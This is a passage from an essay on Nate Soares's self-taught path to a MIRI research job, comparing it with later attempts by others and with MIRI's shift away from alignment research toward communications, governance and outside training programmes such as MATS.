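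Fallenstein's Monster combines this restricted trust with another approach to tiling, named parametric polymorphism after a concept in programming languages, so that agents can also handle goals that don't obviously fit the restricted form. The name refers to how the result looks grafted together, and Fallenstein hoped to find a more elegant replacement. Neither Fallenstein nor Soares specifies in their posts which part of the idea was Soares's, so his contribution is good evidence that he could take part in this research after five months of study, but not that he could have led it.

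### How MIRI came to hire him

Soares writes that he "successfully signaled my competence and my drive to the right people", and that this played a part in his success. He then sets the subject aside. For anyone hoping to do the same, the largest gap in his account is that he doesn't say who those people were, how he reached them or how the workshop invitation came about.

What he published partly explains how five months of study led to a research job. He had been posting reviews of books from MIRI's course list on LessWrong for months, and one reader wrote of watching him post his training and then head off to the workshop. He had also been donating to MIRI since the summer. His *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* explains MIRI's own work in less technical terms and ends with a list of typos and suggestions for improving the paper, so MIRI could use it to judge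 how well he understood the material. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page dates the walkthrough to 03:23 UTC on 13 December. In Seattle it was still the evening of 12 December, the last day of his study period and two days before a workshop on the same subject.

MIRI invited Soares to become an unpaid research associate in early January, and the full-time job followed in March. According to MIRI's hiring announcement, he had worked through much of its course list before the workshop, where he showed that he could contribute "in a variety of ways, including writing". MIRI hired Fallenstein at the same time, citing four workshops and several named results, while Soares had attended one workshop and contributed to one result. Writing probably counted for more in his case, especially as MIRI was trying to describe its open problems to outside mathematicians.

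Soares was also lucky in his timing. In a talk to local supporters, Muehlhauser introduced him and Fallenstein as MIRI's first full-time hires from the 2013 workshops and told the audience to note the date: "March 2014, MIRI starts building its Friendly AI team". Neither was present; Fallenstein was in Britain and Soares in Seattle. MIRI's workshop list still gives Soares's affiliation as Google in May 2014, but this is weak evidence against his stated start date of 1 April because the list also gives Fallenstein's as Bristol.

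### Donating or doing the research

In January, before the offer, a LessWrong commenter asked Soares why he didn't give all his working time to MIRI. He replied that Google paid him for that time and that he donated a fair portion of his salary to MIRI. He said he had not been doing research long enough to be confident it was worth more than his donations. He also needed money to live on, MIRI could support few researchers, and he thought he "should certainly not be at the top of the list" if it began hiring. About two months later, he was one of the first two hired.

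The offer dealt with Soares's living costs but left open whether his research was worth more to MIRI than his donations. If MIRI hired him, it would have to pay for his employment and would lose his donations, so his work had to be worth more than the two combined. He published no figures, but suppose he gave $30,000 a year and would cost $70,000 a year to employ. His research would then have to be worth more to MIRI than $100,000 a year, or about twenty workshops at its estimate of $5,000 each. MIRI knew its own needs and had seen him work, so its offer suggests it thought he would meet that standard. Soares had cited his inexperience as a reason for doubt, but MIRI was better placed to judge that than he was.

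The comparison also depends on whether someone else would have taken the job. If MIRI had another equally good candidate, Soares could have kept donating and the research would still have been done. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2014) was still advertising for a mathematics researcher, offering competitive pay and possible help with visas. That suggests suitable people were scarcer than posts, which strengthens the case for direct work. However, this argument applies to someone MIRI had already tested, not to every programmer considering leaving a well-paid job.

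### The first year

In the first year, besides writing his twelve papers, Soares compiled MIRI's technical agenda and research guide, attended five conferences, and travelled widely to discuss the work. He said he had stayed highly productive throughout.

His early papers grew directly out of the December workshop. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) builds on a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, which showed that certain agents that rely on proofs can tile in suitably well-behaved environments. Soares proved that causal graphs (models of what influences what) with a particular structure are one such environment, and he simplified the conditions the proof needed. The report is from May 2014, his second month in the job. He was still working on the problem he had summarised in December, which helps to explain how he became productive so quickly. He had learned enough logic to work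 on one narrow and very new problem, a much smaller task than mastering the whole subject.

The number of papers is a less reliable measure of what he achieved. MIRI published short technical reports as well as longer papers, and Soares does not say whether his count of twelve includes both. He also had a head start, because he and Fallenstein were already writing several papers together when MIRI announced their hiring in March.

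## Whether others can follow the same path

Soares hoped to inspire others to follow him, and at least one reader documented a similar attempt in detail. In 2018, Alex Turner, who writes on LessWrong as TurnTrout, was a graduate student badly worried about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He had read Soares's posts on self-teaching and set out to work through MIRI's research guide, which Soares had compiled during his first year at the institute.

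### Turner's self-study

Turner worked much as Soares had, reading textbooks, doing the exercises and publishing reviews, at first about one a month. *Becoming Stronger* (TurnTrout) collects his reviews from 2018 to early 2021, which cover thirteen books. Soares had studied two of them, *Naïve Set Theory* and *Computability and Logic*. The others range from linear algebra and statistics to topology and reinforcement learning.

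After a few months Turner began to lose his appetite for textbooks. He had injured his wrists by typing and become somewhat depressed, and for two years he assumed that this was why. In late 2020 he found a different reason, which he describes in *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching* (2021). He was forgetting nearly everything he read. He had become better at writing proofs and reading equations, but he could not recall definitions and theorems unless he used them regularly. In early 2020 an interviewer had asked him to work out an integral that needed only high-school calculus. He couldn't do it, though he had revised calculus the previous spring, and he failed the interview.

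His main advice is therefore to use Anki, a flashcard program that brings each card back at growing intervals, and to review the cards every day. This takes time. One commenter who used Anki on 362 days of a year recorded an average of 19 minutes a day, or about 115 hours in all, nearly a quarter of what Soares spent on his whole course of study. Another reader had tried several times to keep up the habit and never managed it, but endorsed the rest of Turner's advice:

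- Study several subjects at once, so that each idea has time to settle before the next one builds on it.
- Learn the central ideas of a textbook and leave the rest. Turner had been finishing books partly because it looked good on a résumé.
- Choose easier books.
- Accept approximate models at first. Turner once gave up on a high-school chemistry book because he wanted to understand electron shells properly before going on.

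Soares had learned the lesson about easier books by starting *Model Theory* too early. Unlike Turner, he usually read one book at a time. Forgetting probably mattered less to him because he went straight from his books to a workshop on the same subject, and a few months later to a job in it. Turner also remembered real analysis well because he used it in his research. People who copy Soares's timetable without such work to go to will probably forget much of what they learn.

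Turner thinks his lessons might have doubled the benefit of his studies, though he warns that they may not suit everyone. His reading also supplemented a doctorate (he later wrote a retrospective on his "alignment PhD"), whereas Soares went into research without one.

### What two successes can show

In a LessWrong thread about deliberate practice, a commenter who had talked to both men listed what they had in common. Both had taught themselves a lot of technical material and had trained themselves to stop at points most people gloss over and look for a concrete example. They paid attention to which habits of thought worked, looked for their own shortcomings, and tried to deal with emotional obstacles, though the commenter thought both still had important weaknesses there. Above all, they had put in a "pretty ridiculous amount of effort".

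The commenter estimated this effort at a year or two of full-time work, spread over three to five years, and compared it to getting a degree. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is four to eight times the 500 hours Soares reported. Soares counted only one period of study, while the commenter included years of practice in thinking. But the larger figure is a better guide for someone who starts without Soares's background.

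Survivorship bias seriously weakens the comparison, because it starts with two people who succeeded. Others may have had all the same habits and failed. Nobody appears to have counted the people who read Soares's posts, studied for months and never found research work. Two success stories could come from four people trying or from 400, which would mean a success rate of one in two or one in 200.

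MIRI's workshops give a rough estimate of the odds of being hired after being invited to one. By the end of 2013, 35 researchers had attended, and MIRI hired two of them, Soares and Fallenstein, the following spring, or about one in eighteen. Many attendees were academics who may not have wanted a job at MIRI, so the odds were probably better for those who did. The odds of being invited are unknown.

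### If Soares had found LessWrong in 2019

In 2019 Issa Rice asked LessWrong readers whether joining MIRI as a mathematician had become harder since 2013. Rice imagined a Soares six years younger who had just discovered the site, and wondered whether MIRI would have hired him. Rice chose Soares because he had documented his route openly, but acknowledged that Soares might be an outlier.

By Rice's count, MIRI had announced no new mathematicians since mid-2017. Rice suspected that MIRI wanted fewer of them, since the growth of the field should have increased the number of candidates. The proposed explanations amount to a list of what had changed:

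| | 2013 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to meet MIRI's researchers | Research workshops | Summer programme, internships, workshops for computer scientists |
| MIRI's research | Mostly public | Private unless MIRI decides to release it |
| People MIRI wants | Mathematicians | Engineers as well, perhaps mainly engineers |
| Other employers | Very few | OpenAI and several research groups |
| Views a recruit must share | AI is dangerous | AI is dangerous, and MIRI's approach is the right one |

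Some of these changes would have helped Soares. From 9 to 24 August 2019, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, ran a summer programme for mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers that included several days of research alongside MIRI staff. It was longer than the workshop Soares attended, and people could find out about it without knowing anyone at MIRI.

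The demand for engineers might have helped him even more. In a 2018 update for MIRI, Soares wrote that the institute had previously known how to speed up its research only with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", but could now use excellent engineers from many backgrounds. They would write much of their code in Haskell and think about it in terms of type theory, both of which Soares had explored as a hobby in 2008. The imaginary Soares of 2019 could have applied as a programmer, with less need for the 500 hours of logic.

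MIRI's later secrecy would have made Soares's path harder, though. In 2013 he could read MIRI's latest paper, publish a walkthrough and suggest corrections just before he met the people working on it. By 2019 MIRI was keeping most new results private, so an outsider had much less chance to show that kind of understanding.

The question drew only a few replies. One reader, who had found LessWrong in 2018, had nearly the same background as Soares, except for the course in analysis. This reader concluded that MIRI was "full", as a person is after a meal, and decided to get a mathematics degree to avoid missing later research opportunities. Another suggested that many people can produce relevant work occasionally but very few can do it often enough to justify a full-time post. Soares's record before MIRI hired him, a set of book reviews and a share in one result, would not have shown whether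 he could do so, and MIRI took a chance on him.

The degree was a sensible response to uncertainty. It takes far longer than five months, but other employers recognise it, and it keeps its value even if MIRI never hires again.

### A field without agreed standards

Around the start of 2022, a LessWrong member developed this point about risk in *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*. People who study machine learning to work on AI safety can take a well-paid industry job if they fail, or spend a few years in one first to build useful experience. Agent foundations offers neither option, because hardly anyone outside the field needs it. The field also had few potential mentors and no equivalent of passing peer review, so newcomers struggled to find out whether they were any good or to prove it to others.

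The member thought the most likely way in was to live on savings for three to twelve months while producing work to show. Soares had his Google salary and took much less risk.

One commenter accepted nearly all of these facts but disputed what they meant. The commenter argued that the field is "preparadigmatic", meaning that its researchers don't yet agree on which concepts to use, which skills matter or what counts as good work, so a standard course would probably teach the wrong things. On this view, newcomers have to find their own way because the research itself requires it, and a path that spared them this would select the wrong people. The commenter added that MIRI's internships and workshops had produced few new theorists.

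The original poster replied that some of the obstacles select for other things, such as having savings or living near San Francisco. This is a good answer, because whether someone can pay rent for six months without an income doesn't show whether they can invent a new concept. The poster noted that philosophy, too, lacks agreed answers, and that its teachers cope by presenting a wide range of views.

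Others described how small the field was. One commenter reported that a safety session at an effective altruism conference had about a dozen tables, each with its own topic, and that two people came to the one on agent foundations. The same commenter had suggested a PhD-like apprenticeship to people at MIRI and found little interest. Another advised newcomers to publish useful new ideas in academic venues instead of trying to impress MIRI or collect votes on the forum. Soares had done nearly the opposite and succeeded, but at a time when MIRI was looking for people like him.

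### Research under Soares

Getting the job does not guarantee that the work will go well. Thomas Kwa spent a year on a small MIRI team that Soares mentored, starting in September 2022, and went part-time after six months. He discussed the experience in a written conversation, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). The team first studied the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's capabilities may suddenly extend to new situations where its good behaviour does not. It then moved on to the general question of how an ideal goal-directed mind works.

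Kwa was underwhelmed by the results. The team would take up a problem, find after days or months that it was intractable or irrelevant, and drop it, having learned very little. Soares met with them for about four hours a day in one week out of six, so they went long stretches without feedback. He also withheld many of his own ideas because he feared they could help others build more powerful AI. The members needed his approval to share anything he told them outside the group. Since the team's purpose was to absorb his way of thinking, they could hardly tell which of their own ideas they were free to publish.

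Kwa found Soares hard to talk to as well. Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood, and Kwa believes this taught the team to voice less disagreement.

His teammates were more positive. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in 2023, said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. He considered Soares's advice on research methods extremely valuable, though he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment and guessed that poor communication had roughly halved its speed. Vivek Hebbar was still pursuing a research direction he credited to Soares's mentorship. Peter Barnett said his view fell between Kwa's and Gillen's.

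After skimming the conversation, Soares replied that it lacked context. As he remembered it, Hebbar had asked him to mentor the group, and he had offered money but was reluctant to give much personal attention. They settled on occasional meetings, a compromise neither side liked. He added that he hadn't known of any concrete experiments that would solve alignment, and that if he had, he would have been doing them himself.

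The disagreement is mostly about whether vague problems are a flaw in a project or the reason to do it. Gillen wanted to learn how to turn confusion into a definite question, while Kwa wanted definite questions to work on. Soares started in an easier position than either, because in December 2013 MIRI gave him a stated problem, a paper setting out the partial solutions, and an experienced collaborator, Fallenstein.

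Kwa concluded that general research experience matters and that the team had too little of it. For a similar job, he recommended a few years of research, knowledge of MIRI's curriculum, and preferably expertise in another field. Soares would not have met this standard in 2014. Kwa went on to work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, through the fellowship programme MATS. He then joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, according to METR's *Thomas Kwa* page.

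### What MIRI hires for now

The job Soares took at MIRI in 2014 no longer exists. MIRI began to cut back its alignment research in late 2020 and turned to public awareness and governance in 2023 (MIRI 2024). Its Agent Foundations team left in June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for more than a month and had set up a page for donations. A commenter on *MIRI updates* reported that a new network for several former staff had received only relatively small grants.

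Even people who had succeeded on this path and had years of published research had trouble finding an institution to support their work. For anyone planning to retrain in agent foundations, a lack of institutional support is a more serious concern than any difficulty with the textbooks.

In its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI (2025) described two main teams, one telling the public about the danger of superintelligence and the other working out how governments could halt its development. The institute still supported "a small amount" of alignment research. Its purpose had changed, but it was still a sizable organization, expecting to spend about $7.1 million that year.

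MIRI's recruitment for 2026 followed its new purpose. It wanted two to eight people for communications, including writers, an editor, a social media manager and someone to build relationships with journalists. Most of these jobs offered $80,000 to $160,000 a year, and MIRI looked first within its existing network. For governance, *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) advertised an eight-week fellowship at $1,200 a week, partly to find full-time staff. It sought applicants with experience in research or policy, and suggested projects such as detecting when someone is secretly training an AI on monitored chips. Barnett, who had been on Kwa's team, was wondering in 2023 whether the technical problem was too hard and people like him should turn to communications and politics instead.

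A newcomer with five months of self-taught logic would have little to offer in most of these roles. Soares's other interests would be more useful, because MIRI now needs people who can do much of what he gave up in 2013. He had spent a decade thinking about government, economics and how to explain unfamiliar ideas, and he set that aside because MIRI needed mathematicians at the time.

### Programmes that train newcomers

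MIRI's *Careers* page directs early-career researchers to outside programmes where its governance staff mentor. One is MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security). According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, each cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. A single cohort is therefore more than three times the size of MIRI's entire group of workshop researchers up to the end of 2013.

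In summer 2026, MATS fellows spent twelve weeks on research with a mentor. MATS gave each of them a $15,000 stipend, housing, and $12,000 of computing. For the autumn cohort, it advertised that over 80% of fellows receive an extension of six to twelve months. MATS provides much of what Soares had to arrange for himself or never had, including an income that doesn't depend on another job, colleagues at the same stage, and someone to point out mistakes quickly.

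MATS also reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, a figure that its recruitment call limits to those who finished before 2025. The response rate to an earlier survey gives some idea of how reliable such figures are. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes, responded, and that 78% of them were working on alignment or researching it independently.

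Those percentages imply about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they were in the field. The true share would be 36% if none of the alumni who didn't respond were in the field, and 90% if all of them were. It is probably well above 36%, but people with good news are more likely to answer. MATS gives the same warning about its 2025 survey, in which 123 alumni chose to take part. The programme also selects its fellows, and some would have found work in AI safety without it. Even so, a survey with a known response rate is much better evidence about a route than one person's success.

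The Iliad Intensive is closer to the mathematics that Soares studied. It is a month-long, full-time alignment course, held in person every second month, for students with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Leon Lang, David Udell and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel have released its materials through LessWrong, so people who can't attend can work through them at home, preferably with a study partner, which Soares never found.
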